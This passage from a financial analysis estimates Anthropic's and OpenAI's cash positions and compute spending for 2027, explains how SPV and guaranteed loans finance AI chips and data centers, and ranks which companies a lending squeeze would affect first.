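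Revenue is the hardest item to estimate. Sacra reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $80 billion in October. If fourth-quarter revenue was about $22 billion, the total for 2026 would be about $55 billion. The low and high figures for 2027 below correspond to growth of 50 and 200 percent over that total.

| Anthropic in 2027 | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, September 30, 2026 | 131.9 | Filed |
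| Net proceeds of the November share sales | About 117 | Filed |
| Cash at the start of 2027 | About 249 | Estimated |
| Revenue | 83–165 | Estimated |
| Compute | 80–100 | Estimated from filed commitments |
| Staff and other cash costs | 20–40 | Estimated |
| Revenue minus costs | −57 to +65 | Estimated |
| Cash at the end of 2027, with no new funding | 192–314 | Estimated |

Even the worst combination in the table would use less than a quarter of Anthropic's cash. The years after 2027 are more demanding, because Anthropic's existing commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep compute at 58 percent of revenue, as in the third quarter of 2026, it would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, and it would probably sign more contracts in the meantime. A sharp slowdown in 2027 could therefore make investors nervous well before Anthropic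 had trouble paying its bills.

### OpenAI's spending and its cash

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock pay, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). Its expenses were therefore about $23.5 billion, $6 billion more than Anthropic's, while its revenue was about 40 percent lower.

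OpenAI will burn about $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is what a company spends beyond what its business brings in. In February OpenAI expected to burn only about $25 billion in 2026, compared with $8 billion in 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). The increase in expected burn seems to have come mainly from spending, which accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 revenue fell only slightly, from about $36 billion in July to about $35 billion in December.

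The forecast for 2027 depends on OpenAI's revenue tripling to about $105 billion. If OpenAI took in $11–12 billion in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue would have to grow by about 35–40 percent in every quarter of 2027. Anthropic grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, so this rate is possible, but OpenAI would have to sustain it for a year.

Revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion imply that OpenAI would spend $145 billion in 2027, compared with $80 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI will spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would be about 63 percent of that year's spending. Compute was about 70 percent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. If OpenAI's compute share in 2027 is between these two figures, it would spend $90–100 billion on compute and $45–55 billion on everything else.

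OpenAI does not publish its cash balance, but its fundraising allows a rough estimate. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026). If it burned $45 billion over the year and had nothing left from earlier rounds, it would start 2027 with $77 billion. It raised $41 billion in 2025 and burned $8 billion, so it may have carried over another $33 billion, which would bring the total to $110 billion.

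| OpenAI in 2027 | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start of 2027 | 77–110 | Estimated, if investors have paid the March round in full |
| Revenue | About 105 | Reported company forecast |
| Compute | 90–100 | Estimated |
| Staff and other costs | 45–55 | Estimated |
| Cash burn | About 40 | Reported company forecast |
| Cash at the end of 2027, with no new funding | 37–70 | Estimated |
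| Funding round still open | Up to 20 | Reported |

The opening balance is the least reliable figure in the table. Investors sometimes pay for very large rounds in installments, as SoftBank did with its investment in OpenAI in 2025. If OpenAI had received only half of the money from its March round by the end of 2026, it would start 2027 with $16–49 billion, and its planned cash burn alone could use that up.

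OpenAI's behavior suggests that it doesn't think it has plenty of cash. Dina reports that the company has given investors more time to join a $20 billion round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, after reducing the amount it was seeking. It also has to pay more to borrow because it has no credit rating. But a company that expects to burn $40 billion might also raise money early as a precaution.

A stock market listing could bring in much more. OpenAI filed for one in June 2026, according to the data company PitchBook (2026), but has since postponed it. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved. A lower price would disappoint shareholders but wouldn't necessarily leave the company short of cash. At a valuation of $1 trillion, it could raise $40 billion by selling about 4 percent of its shares. It would be in serious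 trouble only if investors were unwilling to buy at close to that price.

Mallaby forecast, before the March round, that OpenAI could run out of money by mid-2027. With the new funding, it probably won't run out before late 2027, unless investors still owe much of that money.

### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and back up

OpenAI's plans for compute have changed several times. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that its target was about $600 billion by 2030. A presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

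Much of the apparent cut in February came from counting fewer years. The original plan averaged $175 billion a year. The February target averages $120 billion a year over the five years from 2026 to 2030, about a third less. The July plan averages $171 billion a year, close to the original rate. Stan cautions that the July figure covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the rise since February may reflect a change of definition.

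Only some of these plans are contracts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's actual commitments through 2030 at $750 billion. If that is right, OpenAI has already committed to more than its February target and would have trouble cutting back to that target without changing some agreements.

The plans also put most of the spending after 2027. If OpenAI spends about $50 billion on compute in 2026 and $95 billion in 2027, the July plan leaves about $711 billion for the following three years, or $237 billion a year. Cash burn rises more slowly because OpenAI expects much higher revenue, $350 billion in 2030, and its partners finance much of the construction. In July, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027 would leave about $64 billion a year for the remaining three years.

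In May OpenAI had expected to burn $305 billion over the same five years. Its forecast fell even though its planned compute spending was well above the February target. Stan attributes the drop to the partners' financing. OpenAI's cash burn therefore understates how much money its plans need from investors and lenders, because some of that money goes to the companies that build for OpenAI.

### How revenue growth changes the gap

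Suppose that OpenAI spends $145 billion in 2027 and Anthropic spends $110 billion ($80 billion on compute and $30 billion on other costs), and that neither lab changes its spending if revenue disappoints. If 2026 revenue is $35 billion for OpenAI and $55 billion for Anthropic, revenue growth of 50, 100 and 200 percent would have the following results. All figures are estimates in billions of dollars.

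| Revenue growth in 2027 | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: revenue | 52.5 | 70 | 105 |
| OpenAI: revenue minus costs | −92.5 | −75 | −40 |
| OpenAI: cash at year-end | −16 to +18 | 2 to 35 | 37 to 70 |
| Anthropic: revenue | 82.5 | 110 | 165 |
| Anthropic: revenue minus costs | −27.5 | 0 | +55 |
| Anthropic: cash at year-end | 221 | 249 | 304 |

At 50 percent growth, OpenAI would have to find $52.5 billion more than it plans to. If it began the year with $77 billion, it would run out of cash in about ten months. If it began with $110 billion, it could get through the year even with no growth, but would end the year with no cash left.

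The same growth rate would be much easier for Anthropic to reach. Its revenue in October was already about 45 percent above its average for 2026, so it could reach nearly $80 billion in 2027 without growing further. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $40 billion at an annual rate, only 14 percent above its total for 2026, so growing 50 percent would still require a lot of new business.

A lab with fewer customers would need less inference, which could lower its costs. If OpenAI saved 25 cents for every dollar of revenue it missed, its gap at 50 percent growth would be about $79 billion instead of $92.5 billion. If Anthropic grew 200 percent, it might have to rent extra compute to serve three times as many customers, so its surplus could be smaller than $55 billion.

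### Which bills can the labs avoid?

A lab that missed its revenue target would try to cut its compute bill, but some of its contracts would make that difficult. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. Sean calculates that these minimums average about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

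The timing of Anthropic's payments may be more flexible than the total. A minimum that covers many years might allow Anthropic to use less in 2027 and more later, depending on when it has to make up a shortfall. Payments also depend on delivery. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, and Microsoft said in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Such delays would reduce Anthropic's bills in 2027 but also leave it with less compute to sell.

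About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24 percent, come from agreements that it can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The other $682 billion is firmer. The best-known cancellable contract is with SpaceX and would cost nearly $45 billion over its full term, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If Anthropic gave the required 90 days' notice on January 1, 2027, it would save about $11 billion that year. SpaceX could also end the contract if another customer offered more.

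Anthropic also has long leases. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a 20-year lease for about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf, which will deliver the capacity in 2027 and 2028. Leases like this account for some of the payments due in the 2030s and 2040s but add relatively little to the bill for 2027.

Resale would help only if another company wanted the capacity and the contract allowed it. The lab would usually still owe the full rent, so it would have to cover any shortfall if it resold the capacity for less. In the third quarter of 2026, when short-term compute was expensive, a lab might have made a profit this way, but by early December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. A lab can also use spare capacity by cutting its own prices, if enough new customers respond. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts already reduced its third-quarter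 revenue growth by about $600 million.

The labs' customers are much freer to leave. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their spending with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which would cover less than two months of Anthropic's expected compute bill for 2027. Anthropic is trying to sign more customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments in return for lower prices, which would make its income more predictable.

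OpenAI has not published the terms of most of its contracts, so it is unclear how much of the $750 billion it could cancel. Newton describes most leading labs' contracts as take-or-pay, which suggests that much of the total is firm. OpenAI could still try to renegotiate. A company that has built a campus for OpenAI might prefer lower or later payments to losing its largest tenant, particularly if rents elsewhere had fallen. Whether it could wait for payment would depend on its own finances, because it may have borrowed to build the campus and would owe interest even if OpenAI paid late.

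## Will lenders keep paying for the computing?

Lenders were still financing the largest AI projects in late 2026, but on worse terms than in the summer. Even the hyperscalers had to pay more to borrow, and companies with low credit ratings sold almost no bonds for about two months. The biggest loans of the autumn came before November 5, when technology shares had their worst day of the year, so there is little evidence yet of how willing lenders are to make more loans of that size.

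### How Anthropic borrows on Broadcom's credit

Anthropic lacked the credit to borrow tens of billions of dollars on its own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the company still gained access to about $35 billion of chips.

A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) called AI XPV Platform borrows $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. It uses the money to buy more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Broadcom manufactures. It leases the chips to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV can sell the chips.

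The debt has three classes. The A1 class is $6 billion and pays 1 percentage point more than US government bonds. The A2 class is $24 billion and pays 5.75 percent. Broadcom backstops both. The B class is $4.5 billion, pays 8.5 percent and has no backstop. If the chips are sold, its lenders get money only after the A1 and A2 lenders have been repaid in full.

If the A2 lenders had also charged 8.5 percent, the SPV would owe another $660 million in interest in a full year. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that saving, because the A2 lenders are repaid before the B lenders and would accept a lower rate for that alone. Broadcom makes the promise because it sells more chips when its customers can borrow.

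The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the chips arrive. This protects them, because they never lend much more than the value of the equipment the SPV has received. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. They have already committed the money, which gives Anthropic some protection from a squeeze in 2027.

### How Google supports the buildings

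Anthropic also needs data centers for its chips. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack will rent the data centers from these companies and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google provides a backstop in case Fluidstack stops paying.

| Project | Developer | Computing capacity (MW) | Debt ($ billion) | Debt per MW ($ million) |
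|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.20 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.73 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.30 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.25 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.70 | 13.3 |

Fluidstack has a ten-year lease at Lake Mariner and can extend it twice, for five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to buy shares in TeraWulf.

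Google's support for each building starts only when its lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has promised to fund any work needed to finish the buildings. That is probably one reason the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent, 2 percentage points more than the A2 chip debt, even though a building keeps its value much longer than a chip.

### How a fall in value reaches the lenders

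Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has a much stronger tenant but very little money from its owners. It has about $30 billion of assets and $27 billion of debt, so the owners' stake is only $3 billion. The table compares Hyperion, in billions of dollars, with a project of the same size that borrows 75 percent of its cost, which is closer to normal. It assumes that the owners have to sell and that nobody has guaranteed the price.

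| Fall in value | Assets are worth | Hyperion: owners keep | Hyperion: lenders lose | 75% debt: owners keep | 75% debt: lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 27.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 21.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

A 20 percent fall in property value would cost Hyperion's lenders 11 percent of their money, while lenders to the more cautious project would lose nothing. Investors accepted the smaller margin for losses because Meta also guarantees the property's value. Meta's leases last only four years, much less than the debt takes to repay, so the lenders needed protection in case Meta left. If Meta moved out when the campus was worth $20 billion and the guarantee covered the whole shortfall, Meta would pay $7 billion and the lenders would lose nothing. Lending to Hyperion is almost as safe as lending to Meta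 itself if the guarantee is large enough.

In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship there, notes that a data center with a sound tenant can keep paying its debts even if technology shares fall. Lenders are at risk when the tenant defaults, or when a loan falls due and nobody will refinance it.

In Anthropic's chip deal, the debt covers nearly the whole price of the chips, so the B lenders absorb the first losses, as the owners do at Hyperion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the SPV still owed the full $34.5 billion. If the chips sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would recover their $30 billion and the B lenders would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. If the chips sold for $20 billion, the B lenders would get nothing and Broadcom would pay the A1 and A2 lenders the $10 billion they were still owed. Broadcom's maximum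 payment is reportedly $29 billion, so the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion.

In practice the debt would shrink as Anthropic paid rent. If equal payments paid off the debt over five years at about 6 percent interest, Anthropic would pay roughly $8.2 billion a year, and the SPV would still owe about $22 billion after two years. If the chips had lost half their value by then, selling them would raise about $17 billion, and Broadcom and the B lenders would together lose nearly $5 billion. The deal is safe for lenders only if Anthropic pays down the debt about as fast as the chips lose value, or if Broadcom can make up the difference.

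### Was money the limit in August?

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the chips and buildings. They arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue took off, so they evidently didn't need to see that growth first. They were also willing to lend $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection.

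Epoch AI expects later deals to be easier. Revenue has grown, so labs can commit to higher rents, and every payment Anthropic makes gives lenders more evidence about how these loans perform. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the first deal as the start of a program to support more than 20 GW of computing through 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips for 20 GW would need up to $690 billion of debt, so most of that money still has to be raised.

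Lenders will finance a young lab if a stronger company backs it. Broadcom or Google backs about 91 percent of the nearly $50 billion in financing. Only the B lenders, who provide the other 9 percent, rely entirely on Anthropic and its chips for repayment.

Hepp thinks Broadcom's guarantee is weakest just when lenders would need it. If Anthropic couldn't pay its rent, demand for AI would probably have fallen, so Broadcom would be selling fewer new chips while covering losses on old ones. Several struggling labs might also be giving up chips at once, which would push down the resale price. Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers before the 2008 crisis, which had guaranteed so much of the same kind of debt that they couldn't pay when it failed.

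Broadcom's exposure has also grown since August. It has backed a second, larger loan for Anthropic's chips, and it lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of rent with notes instead of cash. These amounts partly overlap, because any rent Broadcom covers can repay debt it also guarantees, but they all depend on Anthropic. Broadcom can't keep adding such promises indefinitely without making lenders doubt Broadcom's credit too.

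Anthropic is also a favorable example. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, so investors who lent early soon looked prudent. A lab with slower growth would find it harder to get a second loan. $50 billion is also only about 3 to 6 percent of the $850 billion to $1.5 trillion that the whole buildout might need in 2027. Epoch AI's evidence is good on whether this kind of loan works but weaker on how many the market can absorb.

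### What happened to markets in the autumn

Borrowing was already getting more expensive at the beginning of October. Zitron (2026) reports in *Credit Crunch*, a long critique of AI debt, that the US government was paying about 5.33 percent to borrow for ten years. Lenders consider government bonds nearly risk-free and charge everyone else more, so a higher government rate makes every data center more expensive to finance. AI borrowing may be part of the cause. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said that large bond sales by technology companies were crowding out other borrowers and helping to push up government bond yields.

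Then the shares fell. Alphabet lost more than 12 percent on October 29, its worst day since it went public. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Chip companies' shares fell further, and the PHLX index that tracks them lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, almost the same as a month earlier (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*).

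Lower share prices don't directly stop borrowers from paying interest. In Hepp's stress test, share values fall by $10–14 trillion, but lenders lose at most $140 billion, about 13 percent of the roughly $1.07 trillion of AI-related debt he counts. He expects the first effect on strong companies to be higher interest rates, not defaults.

Bond investors measure the extra risk of lending to a company by its spread, the interest it pays above the government's rate. The spread on ten-year hyperscaler bonds widened by about half a percentage point in 2026, compared with 0.2 points for high-quality industrial companies outside AI, according to a Bank of America analyst in Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). By early October it had widened by about a quarter of a point, so perhaps half of the increase came in the following month, although the two figures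 may not cover exactly the same bonds.

An increase of half a percentage point in interest rates has little effect on whether a data center is worth building. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, with equipment that lasts five years and buildings that last twenty, financing the whole project at 7.5 percent instead of 7 percent adds about $140 million to the yearly cost of 1 GW, or less than 2 percent. Higher rates hurt developers most when they have already agreed on the rent and can't pass on the increase.

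### Which deals shrank or cost more

Low-rated borrowers began making concessions before the stock market fell. CleanSpark, a bitcoin mining company that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with 7.875 percent interest. It also agreed to repay the debt in installments, which leaves less to refinance at the end. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* calls the deal one of the clearest signs that such financing was getting harder. Meta is a very safe tenant, so investors presumably worried that CleanSpark might not finish the building on time.

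Other developers had similar trouble. The four most recent low-rated data center bonds had all sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi UFJ, three banks that had helped finance some of the largest projects, had become more selective.

One cause of their caution was a dispute over an Oracle data center in New Mexico. Oracle told the developer that delays in the power supply were beyond its control, a claim that could excuse or postpone some of its obligations. People familiar with the $18 billion loan told The Information that Oracle would have to pay the rent even without power. But even a contract that seems to guarantee the rent is worth less to lenders if the tenant may contest it. Zitron says that $18 billion of Oracle data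 center debt, apparently the same loan, was trading at 84 cents on the dollar. That is about $2.9 billion below its face value.

Even so, 董 reports that no major deal had been withdrawn by early October. Developers accepted the higher costs because they wanted to open as quickly as possible. A portfolio manager at Manulife, an insurer, said the situation was still a matter of concessions.

By November 9, according to Reuters, some banks that had been competing for AI deals a few weeks earlier were reluctant to finance more of them, even with guarantees from companies such as Google. If that reluctance became general, it would undermine the method Epoch AI describes. But the report relies on unnamed sources, who said the change happened within days of the market's fall, and it doesn't identify a large project that lost its loan.

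The banks may be reluctant partly because they cap how much they will lend to any one industry, and many had already lent a lot to AI. At JPMorgan, a category of property loans that includes data centers had grown from 8 to 12 percent of commercial property lending in three years. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer, told Reuters that lenders were deciding whether they had lent as much as they would "this year." Some may lend again in January, when they set new limits, but others will have to sell existing loans first.

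The two clearest setbacks of the autumn were small. Nebius, a neocloud, dropped a plan to sell low-rated bonds in October. QTS, a data center operator owned by Blackstone, cut a planned sale of private debt from about $800 million to $300 million in November. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-written summary of Bloomberg's reporting, explains that some investors wanted a higher yield while others already held a lot of QTS's debt. Blackstone could have raised the full amount by offering more interest, but it chose not to.

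The low-rated bond market as a whole is more worrying. Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), also AI-written, describes a two-month gap in sales of AI junk bonds (bonds from low-rated companies) that ended only on December 7. These bonds had been an important source of money, with about $55 billion sold in 2026 by early October. A few large borrowers can replace them with bank loans, but small developers often can't.

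On December 7, Bloomberg Intelligence also cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital expenditure for 2027–2030 from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, or from about $318 billion a year to $189 billion. It cited expensive debt and delays in getting power, obtaining permits and bringing new sites into service. The forecast suggests that financing will hold back the neoclouds, but it doesn't show by how much, since some of those projects would have been late even with cheap loans.

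### How long can the hyperscalers keep spending?

Hyperscalers affect total computing more than neoclouds do, and they have not cut back. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). But together they spent about $26 billion more than their businesses brought in. The free cash flow figures in the table come from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results, and the spending plans come from Fitzgerald.

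| $ billion | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Meta | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | 170 |
| Total | −26.1 | 720–740 |

The companies define these terms slightly differently, and a single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion on capital expenditure (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), but it also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of TPUs to sell. Microsoft had a surplus partly because outside suppliers delivered some data center capacity late, so it spent $45 billion instead of the planned amount of about $50 billion.

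Microsoft also lowered its plan for the year by $5 billion for that reason. No hyperscaler in the table blamed a shortage of money. In January the four had planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, so their plans grew by $80 billion or more while their borrowing costs rose.

The hyperscalers will need more outside money in 2027. Amazon expects its capital expenditure to rise significantly, and Yicai (第一财经) mentions an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion in combined spending by the largest companies. The rating agency S&P expects the combined free cash flow of six hyperscalers, including Oracle and SpaceX, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

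Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. If their capital expenditure rose from about $730 billion to $1.3 trillion, the additional $170 billion of debt would pay for less than a third of the increase. The rest would have to come from higher profits, savings, new shares or deals in which another company borrows. The debt and spending forecasts may cover different companies, so this comparison is approximate.

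The four largest hyperscalers can probably sell the bonds. EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley strategists expect them to keep to their plans despite higher borrowing costs, while lower-rated companies may have to spend less. Customers are also still buying, with third-quarter cloud revenue up 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google. A hyperscaler with growing revenue and a good credit rating would be among the last borrowers to lose access to credit.

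Central banks are more concerned about what would happen if lenders changed their minds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from late November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It also found that the autumn's market swings had spread very little so far. The bank estimates that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Beyond Valuations* also identifies risks that could outlast a fall in share prices.

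These are warnings about the financial system, and neither institution predicts that AI companies will be unable to borrow in 2027. But 8 percent is already a large share for so few borrowers. Investors who limit how much they hold of any one company may want a higher return before they buy more, even if they think Amazon is safe.

### What lenders agreed to in the same months

While QTS was struggling to raise $800 million, Anthropic's suppliers arranged a loan nearly 80 times as large. On October 26, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom expects deliveries to start in 2027 (*Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026).

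The structure resembles that of the first deal. A new SPV buys the equipment, the three banks arrange the senior debt, and Blackstone provides the committed part of the junior debt. Broadcom supports the value of the equipment up to the full amount of the senior debt. 杨 notes in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* that the companies have not disclosed that amount. A headline on the same Chinese site earlier in October mentioned $42 billion of senior and $18 billion of junior debt. On those figures, Broadcom would support a smaller share of the debt than the 87 percent it backed in the first deal, and investors would bear more of the risk.

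SpaceX also announced that it would lease $40 billion of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips in a deal involving Apollo, according to Campbell's *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips*. Nebius, which had abandoned its bond sale, instead borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup, secured by its assets. These three deals come to more than $106 billion in about a month. Further plans are less certain. Broadcom was trying to arrange more than $50 billion for a chip it is developing with OpenAI, but had not announced a deal, according to Scott's *Broadcom (NASDAQ* (2026). In August, Nvidia formed partnerships with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI, but most of that money has presumably not been raised yet.

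The totals are strong evidence that lenders were still paying for AI computing at the end of October. They don't show whether lenders will keep doing so in 2027, because the $63 billion deal came ten days before the worst of the market's fall. The banks are committed to providing that money even if they can't sell the loans to other investors. But a bank left holding tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic's chip debt has less capacity to lend for the next deal. The size of the autumn's loans may be one reason banks were turning borrowers away in November.

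Investors still provided money after November 5, though much of it was for shares. Anthropic raised about $117 billion from stock sales later that month. Applied Digital, a data center developer, took out a short-term loan on November 20. In December it was trying to replace the loan by selling $1.49 billion of bonds, partly to pay for a building it will lease to Meta.

The best test of lenders' willingness to keep funding computing is a much larger bond that TeraWulf put on sale on December 7. TeraWulf wants to borrow about $5.25 billion for five years and add $1 billion of its own to build its Kentucky campus for Anthropic. Google guarantees Anthropic's rent until the lab has held a strong credit rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects around 2028. TeraWulf borrowed at 7.75 percent for its Lake Mariner project, which also had Google's support, so the two are easy to compare. If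 the new bond sells at 9 percent, borrowing has become more expensive. If TeraWulf can't sell it even at 11 or 12 percent, a guarantee from Google is no longer enough for a project of this kind.

### What a real shortage of lending would look like

Money would be the binding constraint if projects that had power, chips and a tenant couldn't get a loan at a rate they could afford. For example, a project that needs a 12 percent return becomes pointless once borrowing costs approach 12 percent. High interest rates alone wouldn't prove a shortage, because the amount of computing doesn't change as long as borrowers pay them and keep building.

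If a hyperscaler cut its 2027 spending plan while equipment was available and customers were waiting, that would probably be another sign of a squeeze. A cut caused by late suppliers, like Microsoft's, would not be. Debt issuance is also a rough check. Hyperscalers would have to issue about $210 billion of debt by the end of June 2027 to reach Goldman's forecast. A much lower figure would suggest a squeeze, unless they were also spending less for other reasons or funding more of their spending from profits.

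Equipment was still scarce in the autumn. Intel said shortages of memory, chip packaging and other components were limiting its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). If lenders pulled back in 2027, some of those shortages would ease because fewer companies could afford to order. Shorter waits for chips would then be a bad sign, particularly if finished sites stood empty.

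Rents help distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of customers. They should rise if customers want more computing and developers can't borrow to build it, and fall if customers want less. The unsold servers and falling rents that The Information reported in early December therefore point to weaker demand or a rush of new supply, not a lack of loans. Developers might still find it hard to borrow, because weak demand also makes lenders cautious.

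A squeeze might also be hard to see at first. Hepp expects trouble in AI lending to appear gradually, through failed refinancings, weaker fundraising by private credit funds and delayed projects. Private loans rarely change hands, so their prices give little warning, and a fund can renegotiate a bad loan without telling anyone outside the deal. By the time the losses were public, lenders might already have turned down loans for data centers due to open in 2028.

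## Who would be affected first?

A squeeze would first hit data center developers without tenants, then neoclouds (such as CoreWeave), smaller labs and Oracle. OpenAI has enough money for most of 2027 unless its revenue falls well short of its plans. Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would have the most time before a squeeze affected them. But OpenAI is such a large customer that if it stopped paying its bills, Oracle would be in serious trouble and Microsoft would lose at least half of its AI revenue.

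These effects don't have to include bankruptcy. A company might cancel or delay projects, sell assets, or borrow on terms it would normally refuse.

### Three tests of exposure

A company's exposure depends first on how much new money it must raise in 2027. Cash and loans that lenders have already committed protect it, because nervous investors can't easily take either back. Companies that need more money are safer if they have another profitable business, such as advertising or software, whose earnings can pay for data centers. A company without one may still be able to borrow if a stronger company guarantees its debts, as Broadcom does for Anthropic's chips.

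Applying these tests in order gives the following ranking, from most to least exposed.

| | New money needed in 2027 | Other business | Stronger company behind its debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers without a tenant | Most of the cost of construction | Usually none | None |
| 2. Neoclouds | About $30 billion at CoreWeave | None of any size | Customers, for some loans |
| 3. Smaller independent labs | Much of their spending | None | Rarely |
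| 4. Oracle | Perhaps $40 billion | Business software | None |
| 5. OpenAI | None on its own forecast, up to $16 billion if revenue grows only 50 percent | None | Suppliers, for some projects |
| 6. Chip suppliers | Little | Chip sales | They guarantee other companies' debts |
| 7. Anthropic | None | None | Broadcom and Google |
| 8. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | A lot, but they can borrow easily | Cloud, software, retail and advertising | They don't need one |

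Anthropic and Amazon, the last two in the ranking, are close. Anthropic needs less new money in 2027 than Amazon does, but it would be in more danger if the squeeze lasted several years.

### Developers and neoclouds

A developer without a tenant can offer lenders only land, permits and perhaps a grid connection. If the building opens empty, the developer owes interest and charges for reserved power but receives no rent. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*, an article written partly with AI tools, calls this a particularly difficult situation for lenders.

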